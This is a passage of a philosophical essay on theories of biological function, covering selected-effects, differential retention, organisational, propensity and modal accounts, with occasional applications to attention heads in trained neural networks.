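In the 1960s, Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel deprived kittens of sight in one eye from birth. Within a few months, most neurons in the visual cortex responded only to the other eye, and they stayed that way even if the deprived eye was later opened. Disuse alone can't explain this, because kittens deprived of sight in both eyes kept the usual proportion of neurons that respond to both. Wiesel and Hubel inferred that synapses carrying signals from the open eye had displaced those from the deprived eye.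 Synapses also compete in the muscles of newborn rats, where several neurons connect to each muscle fibre at birth but only one remains after two weeks.

Garson calls this *differential retention*, and defines a trait's function as the activity that contributed to its differential reproduction or retention within a population. The function of the surviving synapses in the kitten's cortex is to carry visual information to the rest of the brain, because that is why they survived. He argues that anyone who accepts the original account should accept this one. The original account is attractive because it explains why a thing is there, separates functions from accidents and allows for malfunction, and differential retention does the same without requiring copying.

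Millikan can also say that the synapse has a function, but less directly. Natural selection favoured brains that adjust their own connections, and a connection that such a brain produces *derives* its function from that general mechanism. Brandon Conley prefers this solution. Garson replies that it gives much the same results but leaves the restriction to copying unjustified.

Even on Garson's account, a synapse doesn't acquire a new function merely by growing stronger. Under Hebb's rule, two neurons become more likely to fire together if one often activates the other. Garson says that if no other synapse loses out, there has been no selection and so no new function. This doesn't settle whether training a neural network involves selection in his sense.

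One worry is that a part could have conflicting functions. The brain's reward system may have evolved to make us pursue food and sex, and then acquire, through one person's learning, the function of making that person pursue cocaine instead. Garson accepts this, and adds that the original account already allows such conflicts, since selection among groups can oppose selection among individuals.

A more damaging objection is that differential retention occurs almost everywhere. Justine Kingsbury gives the example of rocks on a beach, where hard rocks outlast soft ones because their hardness resists erosion. But resisting erosion isn't what their hardness is for, and a rock that crumbles hasn't malfunctioned.

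Garson replied that the rocks aren't a population, because the members of a population affect one another's chances of lasting. One rock on a beach erodes at the same rate whatever happens to the rest. Neander then asked him to imagine the rocks in a pile, where the waves grind them together and the hard ones wear down the soft ones. Garson answered that each member of a population must affect many of the others, not only its neighbours. In a pyramid of ten rocks, only 18 of the 45 possible pairs are in contact, a ratio of 0.4. For synapses competing over a single muscle fibre, the ratio is close to 1, because the success of one means the failure of all the others.

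This reply doesn't work either. Peter Schulte pointed out that in a rockfall, any rock may smash into any other, and Conley made the same point with a machine for tumbling rocks. Garson now concedes that his test fails to exclude such cases. Pierrick Bourrat has suggested accepting that rocks have functions and treating them as an uninteresting case. But Garson thinks a definition of "function" should broadly fit what biologists say, and biologists don't talk about rocks as if they could malfunction.

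Requiring reproduction again wouldn't remove the difficulty, because the original account has similar counterexamples. Clay crystals can probably undergo a form of natural selection, and Kenneth Schaffner imagined a machine that happens to copy smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones. Neither the crystals nor the bearings seem to have functions as a result. Garson has therefore revised his notion of a population, insisting that whether things form one depends on how they actually affect each other, not on where an investigator draws the boundary.

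## The circularity objection and the replies to it

On the selected-effects account, saying that the heart's function is to pump means that pumping explains why there are hearts. Some critics object that we then can't cite the heart's function to explain why there are hearts, because we would be using a fact to explain itself.

Philosophers have also objected that the way we decide which things count as hearts is circular, and that it is circular to say a heart is there because it helps maintain the body that maintains it. These objections share little besides the word "circular", and they need different answers.

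### The definitional circle

On the selected-effects account, as Bigelow and Pargetter point out, what makes an effect a function is that it contributed to survival in the past. They conclude that anyone who accepts the account can no longer explain why a trait has persisted by saying that it serves a function. The problem appears when we put the definition in place of the word:

1. Hearts have persisted because of their function.
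2. The function of hearts is the effect that explains why hearts have persisted.

Therefore, hearts have persisted because of the effect that explains why hearts have persisted.

Someone who wondered why there are still hearts would learn nothing from this about what hearts do. The same thing happens with an induction head, if we suppose for now that training selects components for their effects:

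1. This network has kept its induction head because of the head's function.
2. The head's function is the effect that explains why the network has kept it.

Therefore, this network has kept its induction head because of the effect that explains why the network has kept it.

Naming the effect doesn't remove the circularity. "Hearts have persisted because their function is to pump blood" mentions pumping, but if we substitute the definition again, it becomes "Hearts have persisted because pumping blood is the effect that explains why hearts have persisted." Likewise, the network has kept the head "because predicting repeated text is the effect that explains why the network has kept it". Pumping may well explain why there are still hearts, but the fact *that it explains this* isn't a further cause of their persistence.

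### Survival of the fittest

Bigelow and Pargetter compare the problem to an old complaint about Darwin. People often sum up natural selection as "the survival of the fittest". If "the fittest" just means "those that survive", the slogan amounts to "those that survive survive", which would be true whatever happened in nature. The complaint assumes that being fit consists in surviving, so that we could find out which animals were fit only by waiting to see which lived.

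The usual answer is that fitness is a disposition. In 1979, Susan Mills and John Beatty described it as an organism's propensity to survive and reproduce in a particular environment and population. If two snails have equally thick shells and somebody happens to step on one, the snails were equally fit, although only one survived. A thin-shelled snail could also outlive a thick-shelled one by luck. Since the fitter snail doesn't always survive, "the thick-shelled snails survived because they were fitter" might be false, so it isn't a tautology. We could even judge the snails' fitness in advance by looking at their shells and at the birds that try to break them.

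Explanations of this sort give limited information. "The glass broke because it was fragile" doesn't describe the structure that made the glass fragile, but it does imply that something about the glass made it liable to break under a light knock. That would be false if breaking the glass had taken a sledgehammer.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023), in *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, note that Beatty later admitted that this view of fitness "leaves much to be desired". They complain that it specifies which physical changes are beneficial only in hindsight. This may be a fair criticism of it as a full theory of fitness, but to answer the charge of tautology, Mills and Beatty needed only to show that being fit differs from surviving.

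Bigelow and Pargetter think the selected-effects account repeats the mistake Darwin's critics made about fitness, because it defines a function by actual survival. They would define a function as a present tendency to improve the bearer's chances of survival. "It survived because it had a function" would then be no emptier than "it survived because it was fit".

### Explaining hearts without the word "function"

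A defender of the selected-effects account can accept every substitution above and still explain why there are hearts. Animals whose hearts pumped blood well left more offspring than those whose hearts pumped it badly, and their offspring inherited similar hearts. This explanation doesn't use the word "function", so no definition of that word can make it circular.

The claim that selection preserved hearts because they pumped blood could also have been false. Selection might have preserved them because they warmed the blood, with circulation as a by-product. To test this, a biologist could compare animals whose hearts differ in how well they pump but not in how much heat they produce. The corresponding claim about a network is that earlier versions of the attention head predicted repeated text, that this lowered the loss, and that gradient descent preserved the head's weights for that reason.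 This too could be false. If such heads formed just as readily in networks trained on text that never repeats, something else would have to explain them.

The explanation becomes trivial only when we label the effect "the function". Suppose an investigator finds that a cigarette started a fire. "The cause of the fire started the fire" is trivial, but "a cigarette started the fire" is not, even though "the cause of the fire" refers to the cigarette. In the same way, "pumping" and "the function of the heart" can refer to the same effect, but only "pumping" makes the explanation informative.

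Even a statement that doesn't name the effect has some content. The conclusion about hearts presupposes that some effect of hearts explains why they have persisted, and not every trait has persisted because of an effect. García-Valdecasas and Deacon mention that heart muscle is red and that animals reliably inherit this colour, although selection never favoured hearts for being red. "The redness of hearts has persisted because of its function" is therefore false, which it couldn't be if it were a tautology.

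The human appendix is a more disputed case. On one version of the selected-effects account, it has no function because it hasn't helped us survive recently. But as Capraru notes, some researchers have suggested that it shelters useful bacteria during gut infections, and that this is why we have one. These researchers disagree with the first view about what happened to our ancestors, not just about what "function" means.

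Capraru adds that a function statement needn't specify the kind of history involved. Saying that stomachs are for digestion implies only that some causal history explains today's stomachs by their contribution to digestion. Aristotle and William Paley, a theologian who argued that living things must have a designer, would have disagreed with Darwin about what that history was, but not about whether there was one. So someone who suspected that stomachs were an accident can learn something from "stomachs are there because of their function", even without the details of that history.

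Bigelow and Pargetter are still right that, on the selected-effects account, having a function never helps to cause a trait's initial spread. The first camouflaged moth survives because its pattern hides it, and the pattern acquires a function only later. Biologists who say that a new trait spread because of its function would therefore have the order of events wrong.

It isn't obvious how much this matters. If those biologists mean that the trait spread because of what it did, we can rewrite their statement without losing anything they wanted to explain. If they mean that function is a property that helps things survive, they need a different definition, such as the dispositional one. But even on that definition, "the pattern spread because it tended to help moths survive" explains little until someone adds that it hid them from birds.

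The defence depends on evidence of what earlier hearts did, beyond the fact that hearts still exist. Otherwise, we would be inferring the heart's function from its presence and then using that function to explain its presence.

### Which things are hearts?

Besides the definitional circle, which concerns the explanation of why a thing is there, a second circle threatens the claim that the thing has a function at all. According to the selected-effects account, the function of your heart depends on what earlier hearts did, so we need to know which past things were hearts. Nanay (2010), in *A Modal Theory of Function*, argues that we can't determine this without already relying on functions.

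Many philosophers think that what makes something a heart is that it is for pumping blood. Neander herself wrote that "most biological categories are only definable in functional terms." If so, we seem to go round in two steps:

- Why is this organ for pumping blood? Because it is a heart, and selection favoured hearts for pumping blood.
- Why is this organ a heart? Because it is for pumping blood.

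Nanay considers other ways of classifying organs. One is by shape and structure, but the hearts of different species look very different, and a badly malformed heart is still a heart. Another is by what an organ actually does, but a malformed heart may not do what other hearts do.

A more promising idea is to classify organs by descent, so that two organs are of the same kind if they come from a common ancestral organ. But an eagle's wings and the forelegs of an ancient amphibian have a common origin, and if we count them as the same kind, an eagle's wings may be for crawling. We could try to avoid this by counting only recent ancestors, but Nanay replies that only function determines what should count as recent. We put an eagle's eyes in the same category as the amphibian's eyes, even though the amphibian is just as distant an ancestor in both cases. The difference, he says, is that selection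 kept favouring eyes for the same thing but began to favour forelimbs for something new.

His description of that difference suggests a way out of the circularity, which Neander and Rosenberg (2012) take in *Solving the Circularity Problem for Functions*. Organs form lineages. Your heart, for example, belongs to one that includes your mother's heart and her mother's. We can divide a lineage into stretches according to what selection favoured at the time. In one stretch of the forelimb lineage, selection favoured limbs good for crawling, and in a later stretch, limbs good for flying. Limbs in the later stretch are for flying, and they are wings. The pattern of selection determines both their function and their kind, so we don't have to define either in terms of the other.

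Nanay (2012) answers in *Function Attributions Depend on the Explanatory Context* that we can't pick out the lineage without classifying its members first. When we say that your heart is in the same lineage as your mother's heart, we have already identified one of her organs as a heart. Otherwise we would have no reason to connect your heart to that organ instead of to her liver.

Capraru's reply in *Note on the individuation of biological traits* (2018) seems good. Your kidneys grew through developmental mechanisms that you inherited from your parents, and versions of the same mechanisms produced your parents' kidneys. A biologist could describe this inheritance in terms of genes, chemical signals between cells and so on, without calling anything a kidney or mentioning what it is for. We can connect your parents' kidneys to your grandparents' in the same way. If A is in the same lineage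 as B, and B is in the same lineage as C, then A is in the same lineage as C, so we can go back ten million years one generation at a time.

This also deals with an argument that Neander and Rosenberg had made earlier. Over a very long period, evolution can replace nearly all the genes that control how an organ develops, and it may then seem that only the genes' functions make it the same developmental process. But no process changes all its genes in a single generation, so we can follow the changes step by step, as we can follow a ship whose owners replace one plank a year.

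A malformed heart still belongs to the lineage of hearts, because the mechanisms that made it also make other hearts in its species. We need the history of selection to explain why it counts as *malformed*, but not to place it in the lineage. Some organs may share too much of their development for this method to separate them. For example, it may be unclear whether your left kidney descends from your mother's left kidney or from both of her kidneys. This makes no difference to what your kidney is for, because selection favoured both for the same effect.

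Within a single training run, a part of a neural network is easier to follow than a part of an animal. An attention head has a fixed place in the network, such as the third head in the fifth layer, so researchers can find it at every checkpoint without knowing what it does. When two networks are trained separately, neither network's induction head descends from the other's, and researchers put both in the same category because both pass the same test on repeated random tokens. This classification isn't circular, because the test measures what a head does, not what it is for. But it means that a head that fails the test isn't an induction head at all, so it can't be a malfunctioning one.

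On Nanay's *modal* theory, the function of your heart depends on what that very heart would do if things were slightly different, not on any comparison with other hearts. Roughly, pumping is its function if, in the most similar possible situations in which it pumps, pumping helps you or your relatives pass on your genes. A heart that has stopped can still have this function, because it would help if it pumped.

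Neander and Rosenberg object that the theory gives the wrong result for adults who can't digest lactose, the sugar in milk. Digesting it would benefit them, so the theory seems to imply that part of their digestive system is malfunctioning, even if being unable to digest lactose is normal for people of their ancestry. Nanay replies that which situations count as similar depends on what we want to explain. The part is for digesting lactose if we hold the surroundings fixed and vary the person's body, but not if we hold the body fixed and vary the surroundings.

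One drawback of this reply is that two doctors who disagreed about whether a patient was malfunctioning could both be right. Another is that what your heart would do in some other situation doesn't explain why you have a heart. Nanay's theory avoids the classification circle, but it doesn't let us explain a component's presence by its function.

### Parts that maintain what maintains them

The heart helps to maintain the body that maintains it, partly by supplying its own muscle with oxygen. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, define functions by loops of this kind. On their account, a trait has a function if it meets three conditions:

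1. The trait contributes to maintaining the organisation of a system.
2. That organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait.
3. The system is differentiated, meaning that it has distinct parts that contribute in different ways.

This mutual dependence is called *closure*. Pumping is a function of the heart because the body depends on it, but making a thumping sound isn't, because the body would keep going just as well if the heart were silent. The third condition, that the system has separate parts that do different jobs, excludes things like candle flames, which help to keep themselves burning by melting the wax that feeds them.

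We can say that the heart is there because of the body, and the body is there because of the heart, without circularity if each explains only later states of the other. The heart's beating at noon helps keep the body alive a minute later, which helps keep the heart beating a minute after that. Nothing in this chain explains itself or anything earlier. The explanation would be circular if the states of the heart and the body at noon were each explained by the other. Similarly, a shop can stay open this month because last month's sales paid the rent, and this month's sales can pay next month's rent.

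This explains why a heart is still there, but not how it came to be there. The embryo's development explains that, and earlier generations explain why embryos develop hearts.

Reproduction makes the difficulty worse. A donkey's semen doesn't help maintain the donkey that produces it, so the first condition seems to imply that semen has no function. In *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*, Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) extended the account to cover such traits by letting the relevant organisation span more than one generation.

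Artiga and Martínez (2015), in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, argue that this extension turns the account into the kind of theory it was meant to replace. On the extended account, semen has a function because it has helped to maintain a lineage of donkeys, which produces semen. On the older kind of account, this donkey's semen exists because semen helped the donkey's ancestors to reproduce. Both descriptions cite the same facts about past donkeys. They also think the argument applies to functions in general, not only to those involved in reproduction.

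Mossio and Saborido (2016) reply in *Functions, Organization and Etiology* that the relevant system isn't the lineage. They treat closure as a network of mutual dependencies, which we describe without referring to time or to what produced what. This does distinguish their definition from a historical one, as a wiring diagram differs from a record of how somebody built the machine.

But the reply makes it harder to use the account to explain why a part is there. The heart's dependence on the body explains the heart's persistence only because the heart has already been beating and the body has already been feeding it. Once we take time into account, we are explaining the heart by its past effects, as Artiga and Martínez claim.

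The organisational account remains at least partly distinct from the selected-effects account, which requires selection, because a loop can maintain itself without any rivals. A minute after Swampman appears, his heart is still beating partly because of what it did during that minute, so an organisational account can give it a function almost at once.

Because the organisational account doesn't require selection, it has to exclude doubtful cases in some other way. Garson objects that many simple systems that don't seem to be alive also have closure. Capraru argues that the account also leaves out some real functions. The parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* apparently alters the behaviour of infected mice in ways that help the parasite spread. The altered behaviour seems to be for spreading the parasite, but it doesn't help maintain the mouse, or the mouse and parasite together.

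The account doesn't easily fit a finished language model. An induction head's weights are stored numbers that stay the same even if the model never processes a repeated passage, so the head's activity does nothing to maintain it. Training may come closer to closure. An induction head can use information from a previous-token head, and gradient descent may preserve both as a result. Even so, the training program and the computer do all the maintenance, and they would keep running if neither head had formed, whereas an animal's body would stop working without a heart.

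### Whether selection does any work

García-Valdecasas and Deacon think the selected-effects account leads to a regress. In their view, natural selection is a passive filter on traits. Organisms, not selection, pump blood, build hearts and produce offspring, and they must produce more offspring than will survive before selection has anything to filter. Similarly, a growing brain must build more synapses than it will keep before any can be filtered out.

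If hearts have their function because selection favoured earlier hearts, we have to ask why it favoured them. On the selected-effects account, those hearts got their function from the selection of still earlier hearts, and so on back. García-Valdecasas and Deacon conclude that the account never explains the source of the heart's function, because it always assumes that some earlier organ was already working.

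The account does assume this, but the regress isn't vicious. Selection could favour an early heart because it moved blood, even if that wasn't yet its function. The first organ to move blood usefully did not have that function, but its descendants acquired it because the first organ had moved blood usefully. A regress would arise only if a thing had to have a function before it could be useful, which defenders of the account deny.

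García-Valdecasas and Deacon are right that selection doesn't explain how a heart moves blood. To explain that, we need to describe its muscle, valves and energy supply. But this is a functional explanation of a capacity, and the selected-effects account is meant to explain why the heart is there.

They prefer to define function by the work an organism does from moment to moment. Left to itself, a body cools and decays, as physical systems tend to do, so staying alive takes constant work. A mammal, for example, burns energy to replace the heat that escapes through its skin, and we can measure how fast it does so. They compare this rate of work to a projectile's velocity at an instant. They argue that because we can assign the work a size and direction at a given moment, we can identify a function without appealing to past selection or future benefit.

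The comparison doesn't remove time as completely as they suggest, since we calculate velocity at an instant from how far the projectile travels in shorter and shorter intervals around that instant. The proposal also doesn't easily account for idle parts. A bee that hasn't yet stung anything isn't using its sting, but the sting is still for defence.

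## Functions as present dispositions

A bee that has never stung anything still has a sting that would drive off an attacker. On the dispositional account, that tendency is enough to make defence the sting's function. Bigelow and Pargetter, who call their version the propensity theory, hold that a part has a biological function if and only if it gives its bearer a "survival-enhancing propensity". A propensity is a disposition that makes an outcome more likely without guaranteeing it. The part must improve the creature's chances of survival in its *natural habitat*, since a thick coat that keeps an animal alive in the Arctic could kill it in a desert.

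Taken literally, this definition gives the wrong result for honeybees, which usually die after stinging a mammal. But Bigelow and Pargetter model functions on fitness, which covers reproduction as well as survival. They could therefore say a part has a function if it makes its bearer more likely to survive, reproduce or help its relatives do so. They also leave open how much more likely. The part might have to raise the probability of survival above some threshold, or only make survival significantly more probable than it would be without the part. The second option seems better, because most young fish die however good their fins are.

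Bigelow and Pargetter arrive at their definition by asking what happens while selection favours a trait. Sweating spread because it cooled animals, and it must have done so fairly often when they were hot. A long run of lucky accidents could in principle have had the same result, but it is far more likely that sweating gave animals a standing tendency to cool down whenever they overheated. If selection favoured sweating because of that tendency, Bigelow and Pargetter see no reason to withhold the word "function" until selection has finished, so on their view sweating had its function from the first animal that sweated.

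We can't describe such a tendency without mentioning a later effect, because it is a tendency to *do* something. But the effect doesn't have to act on the past, any more than breaking has to act on the past when we say that a glass broke because it was fragile. Take a horse on a summer's day:

1. In the cool of the morning, the horse has glands that would cool it if it overheated.
2. At noon, it overheats.
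3. The glands cool it, so it survives, partly because of the structure its glands already had that morning.

If the day had stayed cool, the glands would have had the same tendency without showing it. There would then have been no later event that could have acted backwards in time, as Tugby points out about a knife that never cuts anything.

This answers all three arguments against future effects, provided we want to explain the horse's survival. The tendency comes before the survival it explains, and it exists even if the horse never overheats. It also isn't redundant, because glands without it would have to be built differently.

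Bigelow and Pargetter want one theory to cover both organisms and tools. In their general version, a thing has a function when its effects give it a propensity to be *selected*. Nature selects among organisms, and people select among artefacts. An artefact's function depends on what people have in mind when they choose or keep it, not on what its first maker had in mind. The stone that fell into a mosaic and became a sundial is for telling the time because people would choose to keep it for that. Craftsmen copy the hammer handle without understanding it, but it is for balance because they would pick a balanced hammer over an unbalanced one, even if they couldn't say why.

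### Where the two accounts disagree

The propensity theory and the selected-effects account agree about most organs, since organs that have been useful for millions of years are usually still useful, but they disagree about the first moth with a camouflage pattern. Bigelow and Pargetter think the pattern has a function from the start, so the moth may survive because of that function.

They also imagine a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago. On the selected-effects account, nothing in that world has a biological function, although its hearts pump just as ours do. Millikan answers as she does about Swampman and adds a comparison with litmus paper. In our world, having the right dispositions reliably indicates that an organ has a function, just as turning litmus paper red reliably indicates acidity. But being acidic doesn't consist in turning the paper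 red.

Mitchell, in *Function, Fitness and Disposition* (1995), defends a version of the selected-effects account but finds this reply unsatisfying, because anyone who thinks that the two hearts have the same function will simply reject the comparison. She distrusts intuitions about invented worlds and looks for a real pair of lookalikes. Monarch butterflies taste bad, and a bird that has tried one learns to avoid butterflies with its bright markings. Viceroy butterflies have nearly the same markings, and birds avoid them too. In Mitchell's account, viceroys are good to eat, so their markings have the function of deceiving birds, whereas the monarch's have the function of warning them. She concludes that two structures can look alike and have the same present effect but differ in function because their histories differ. (David Ritland and Lincoln Brower had reported in 1991 that birds find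 viceroys unpalatable as well, but any harmless mimic would do for her argument.)

However, a dispositional account can tell the two sets of markings in this example apart without appealing to history. If monarchs disappeared, birds would learn that the tasty mimic was good to eat, and its markings would stop protecting it. The monarch's markings would still work if the mimic disappeared. The two sets of markings therefore have different dispositions now.

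When a change in the environment makes a useless structure useful, the structure has a function straight away according to the propensity theory, which often seems right. But the theory also seems to imply that the heart's thump has the function of alerting doctors, because doctors now use the sound to diagnose illness and this saves lives. Bigelow and Pargetter admit that this implication sounds wrong.

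They reply that the problem is that the thump is an unavoidable by-product of pumping, not that it lacks an evolutionary history. Other new traits seem to have functions without one. The thump helps the patient to survive, but it doesn't contribute to *its own* persistence, because everyone's heart would make the noise whether or not doctors listened. They suggest that a careful statement of the theory might exclude such automatic contributions, but they don't supply one.

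Adding this exclusion would change the theory more than they acknowledge. The original definition requires only that an effect improve the animal's chances, while the amended one requires that the part's own persistence depend on the effect, which brings the theory closer to the selected-effects account. Whether an effect counts as a function could also depend on the available alternatives. If some people were born with silent hearts, doctors would miss more of their illnesses, the noise would no longer be unavoidable, and alerting doctors could become its function.

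The opposite case is a trait that used to help and now does harm. The pale wings of peppered moths hid them on clean tree trunks but made them conspicuous where factory soot had blackened the trees. Bigelow and Pargetter would say that hiding the moths was the function of pale wings in such places, and they see little point in insisting that it still is. Just after the change, though, we might still regard clean woodland as the moths' natural habitat, and then the wings would still have the function of hiding them. They accept that there is no sharp moment at which the sooty woodland becomes the natural habitat.

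Their criticism works best against a selected-effects account in which functions last forever. In Godfrey-Smith's version, published seven years later, a trait also loses a function once selection has stopped maintaining the trait for that effect. Both accounts then let the wings keep their function for a while longer, and neither specifies how long.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical bird species whose wings stop helping it to survive, perhaps because of a new airborne predator. Some people may think the wings still have a function. Researchers would still want to know what the wings contribute to flight, but that is a question about how the bird flies, and they could answer it without deciding whether flying is good for the bird.

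### What a present disposition explains

Mitchell's main objection is that the propensity theory doesn't explain why a part is there. She first made this objection in a 1993 comment on Bigelow and Pargetter's paper. She illustrates it with primates, whose males are often larger than the females. Darwin thought that large males won more contests for mates. Robert Selander suggested in 1972 that the size difference lets the two sexes eat different foods.

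Timothy Clutton-Brock and Paul Harvey tested these ideas by comparing species. If the size difference between the sexes evolved because of food, it should appear in monogamous species, where a male and a female feed together. If it evolved because of competition for mates, it should appear in polygamous species, where a winning male gets several females and a loser may get none. They found it in the polygamous species, which supports Darwin's explanation.

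Suppose the function of a male's large size is to win contests. Mitchell says that on the propensity theory, this explains why a large male has more offspring than a small one, while on the selected-effects account, it explains why males are large. She doesn't think either answer is mistaken. Biologists ask both questions, and the two accounts concern different uses of the word "function".

Bigelow and Pargetter could reply by appealing to a past disposition. Some ancient male was larger than his rivals, his size disposed him to win contests, and he therefore had more offspring, who inherited his size. On their theory, his size already had its function, so they can say that large size spread because of its function, and mean it literally. The selected-effects account doesn't allow this claim about the first large males.

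This reply explains why males are large today, but only by adding history to the function statement. "Large size is for winning contests" could also be true of a single male whose size is due to a new mutation, but it wouldn't explain why he is large. If we know only what a part is disposed to do now, we can predict that it will help its bearer and may therefore last or spread, but we can't infer how it got there.

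### Dormitive virtues

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a would-be doctor explains that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep. Explanations that cite a propensity to help an animal survive may seem just as empty.

Explanations that cite dispositions aren't completely empty. Saying that a glass broke because it was fragile isn't empty either. Dispositions also group things made of different materials. Mitchell notes that hens' eggs break when somebody drops them and marble eggs don't. Many different molecular structures can make a thing break like this, and "fragile" covers them all. Similarly, bad taste and thick shells both protect animals from predators, and biologists may want to describe what they have in common. The doctor's explanation is disappointing because his listeners already knew that opium made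 people sleepy and wanted to know how it did so.

A more serious worry is whether dispositions cause anything at all. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson (1982), in *Three theses about dispositions*, argue that they don't. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. Every disposition has a causal basis, such as the molecular structure that makes a glass fragile.
2. The basis is distinct from the disposition, since another fragile thing might have a different structure.
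3. When somebody drops the glass, its structure and the impact are enough to cause the break.

Therefore, the fragility has no causal work left to do.

Pargetter, who co-wrote the earlier paper, wrote *Functions* with Bigelow five years later. The two papers are consistent, because Bigelow and Pargetter say that when a function leads to survival, the cause is the animal's physical form and its relation to the environment. The function explains survival by indicating that the animal has some structure of the right sort.

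But this weakens what they regard as the most important argument for their theory, that a propensity can play a causal role in an explanation, whereas a historical origin by itself can't play much of one. If the physical structure does all the causing, a propensity explains only by pointing to something else that is a cause. A history of selection also points to a cause, the blood that earlier hearts pumped.

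Bigelow and Pargetter's position would be stronger if dispositions were causes after all. McKitrick (2005), in *Are dispositions causally relevant?*, argues that they are causally relevant on the most plausible accounts of causal relevance. For instance, if a cause is anything the effect wouldn't have happened without, fragility seems to qualify, because the glass wouldn't have broken if it hadn't been fragile. Whether we should accept that test, or require a cause to make its own contribution to the effect, is a dispute about causation in general that facts about hearts or stings won't settle.

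### The natural habitat

The propensity theory also requires us to identify an animal's natural habitat without already knowing what the animal's parts are for. Millikan raised this problem in 1989 for dispositional accounts in general. Her desk lamp is disposed to light up when somebody presses the switch, but not when it is unplugged, under water or at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit. If we say that it lights up under *normal* conditions, and "normal" means "such that the lamp works as it is supposed to", we have assumed the function we were trying to define.

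Normal conditions also cannot be average conditions. Averaged over the whole universe, conditions are close to those of empty space near absolute zero. Averaging only over the places where mice live doesn't solve the problem. Millikan imagines that somebody throws every mouse except one, called Amos, into outer space. Outer space would then count as Amos's "normal" surroundings, because almost all mice would be there, and his main disposition in those surroundings would be to explode.

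We could instead choose the conditions in which Amos would do best. These would include a world without cats, a drug in his water that stopped him from ageing and, if he were diabetic, somebody to give him insulin. Millikan concludes that we have to mention history, with a phrase like "the conditions in which mice have lived when their dispositions helped them to survive".

Bigelow and Pargetter face a similar difficulty with organs. A healthy kidney in a patient with a failing heart may do nothing to keep the patient alive, yet it still has its function. They explain this by saying that organs have natural habitats too. A kidney's habitat is the rest of the body, and its function is what would help if the other organs were working. But they describe this habitat as a "functioning, healthy, interconnected system of organs". If the kidney's function depends on a functioning heart, and the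 heart's on functioning kidneys, the explanation is circular.

They also say that the system should be the type usual for the species. If we relied on that description alone, we would identify a normal heart by what most hearts in the species do. This avoids the circle, but if a disease became so common that most members of a species had failing hearts, a failing heart would be part of every kidney's natural habitat.

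The propensity theory could define a mouse's natural habitat as wherever mice have lived for the last few thousand years, whether or not selection was going on there. But Swampman has no ancestors and so no ancestral habitat. Even this limited appeal to history would make it hard for the theory to give his heart a function, and the theory would lose one of its main advantages over the selected-effects account.

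Another option is to drop the idea of a single natural habitat. Denis Walsh defines a trait's function relative to a *selective regime*, which includes everything in the surroundings that could affect the fitness of animals with the trait. A thick coat would then have a function relative to the Arctic but none relative to the desert. We would no longer need to choose one of them as the natural habitat, but we would have to name a habitat whenever we said what the coat is for.

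We would face the same choice with a trained network. An induction head is useful when text repeats itself, so its usefulness depends on whether we consider the text used in training or the text that people later give the model. The head's persistence also depends on different things during and after training. During training, gradient descent responds to how a small change in the head's weights would alter the loss, which resembles a present propensity for selection. After training, the weights are fixed, and helping users preserves the head only if it affects which models people keep.

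Even when the habitat is settled, a part may lack the disposition altogether. Millikan mentions a defective can opener that won't open a can however hard anyone forces it. The can opener is still for opening cans, just as a badly diseased heart is still for pumping blood. Bigelow and Pargetter could say that hearts *in general* tend to help by pumping, and that this heart shares their function. Godfrey-Smith noticed that they write sometimes about a single trait and sometimes about a whole kind, and thought only the second reading was plausible. But then they need to say what makes the diseased organ a heart, which is the same classification problem that the selected-effects account faces. Tracing the organ's inheritance would solve it, but would make function depend on history again.

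### Nanay's nearby possibilities

Nanay's modal theory avoids the problem of classification, because it doesn't compare your heart to other hearts. Its full definition, in *A Modal Theory of Function*, relies on *possible worlds*, which are complete ways that things could have been. A world in which you had skipped breakfast is closer to the actual one than a world without gravity. Doing F is a function of a part at a certain time if and only if:

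1. in some relatively close worlds, the part is doing F at that time, and this contributes to the organism's inclusive fitness, which includes its relatives' reproduction as well as its own, and
2. some of those worlds are closer than any world in which the part is doing F and this does not contribute.

Your eyes can't see anything in a dark bedroom, but they still have their function because there is a close possible world in which the light is on and seeing helps you. If all the light in the universe had vanished, that world might be too distant to count. Nanay replied to his critics that whether a world is close enough depends on what we are trying to explain.

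Under the second condition, not every imaginable benefit counts as a function. Nanay could use his left foot as a paddle, and this would help him if fast swimming made him famous. But in the closest possible worlds where he paddles with it, he gains nothing, so paddling isn't its function. He accepts that paddling may be a function of Olympic swimmer Michael Phelps's feet.

The theory has trouble with the heart's thump. Suppose a doctor hears something wrong with your heartbeat and her treatment saves your life. The sound has then helped you in the actual world, which is closer than any other, so on this theory alerting the doctor was one of its functions. Nanay might accept this, since he grants that function is closely tied to usefulness. But the example gives reason to doubt that his theory separates functions from useful accidents. Leahy and Huber (2017), in *Two arguments for the etiological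 theory over the modal theory*, prefer the selected-effects account, and argue that a proper theory of how traits lose functions removes one of the objections that seemed to favour Nanay's view.

### Cohen's consequence laws

Bigelow and Pargetter's dispositions belong to a part that already exists. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History* (1978), the philosopher G. A. Cohen described how a disposition could explain why something comes to exist. He was defending Marx's claim that societies have the economic arrangements they do because those arrangements help them develop their productive powers. Critics objected that this explained the arrangements by their later effects.

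Cohen replied that what does the explaining is an earlier fact about the society, namely that a certain arrangement *would* have a certain effect there. Such explanations rely on what he called *consequence laws*, which have this form:

*If it is the case that, if an event of type E were to occur at time t₁, it would bring about an event of type F at time t₂, then an event of type E occurs at time t₃.*

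We can shorten this to (E → F) → E. The part in brackets describes a disposition of the situation, which can hold before any E has happened. The effect F appears only inside the brackets, as something that E would bring about. So the law doesn't require F to cause E.

Mitchell describes a case that we can put into this form. The Maring people of Papua New Guinea went through cycles of war and truce, and the victors in a war sometimes took the losers' land. Some anthropologists explained the wars by this benefit. Let E be a group's going to war and F its gaining land that it needs. A Cohen-style explanation would run:

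1. This group is short of land, and if it went to war, it would gain land that it needs.
2. Whenever a Maring group is in that position, it goes to war.

Therefore, this group goes to war.

The first premise is true before the war begins. If we change "would gain" to "would probably gain", the explanation also covers a group that fights for land and loses.

Jon Elster, a social theorist, objected to explanations of this kind in several works, including the 1982 article *Marxism, Functionalism, and Game Theory*. He argued that showing that a practice benefits a group isn't enough, and that we need a mechanism by which the benefit keeps the practice going. In his view, this is usually a feedback loop. If X is a practice, Y its effect and Z the group that benefits, he required that:

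1. Y is an effect of X.
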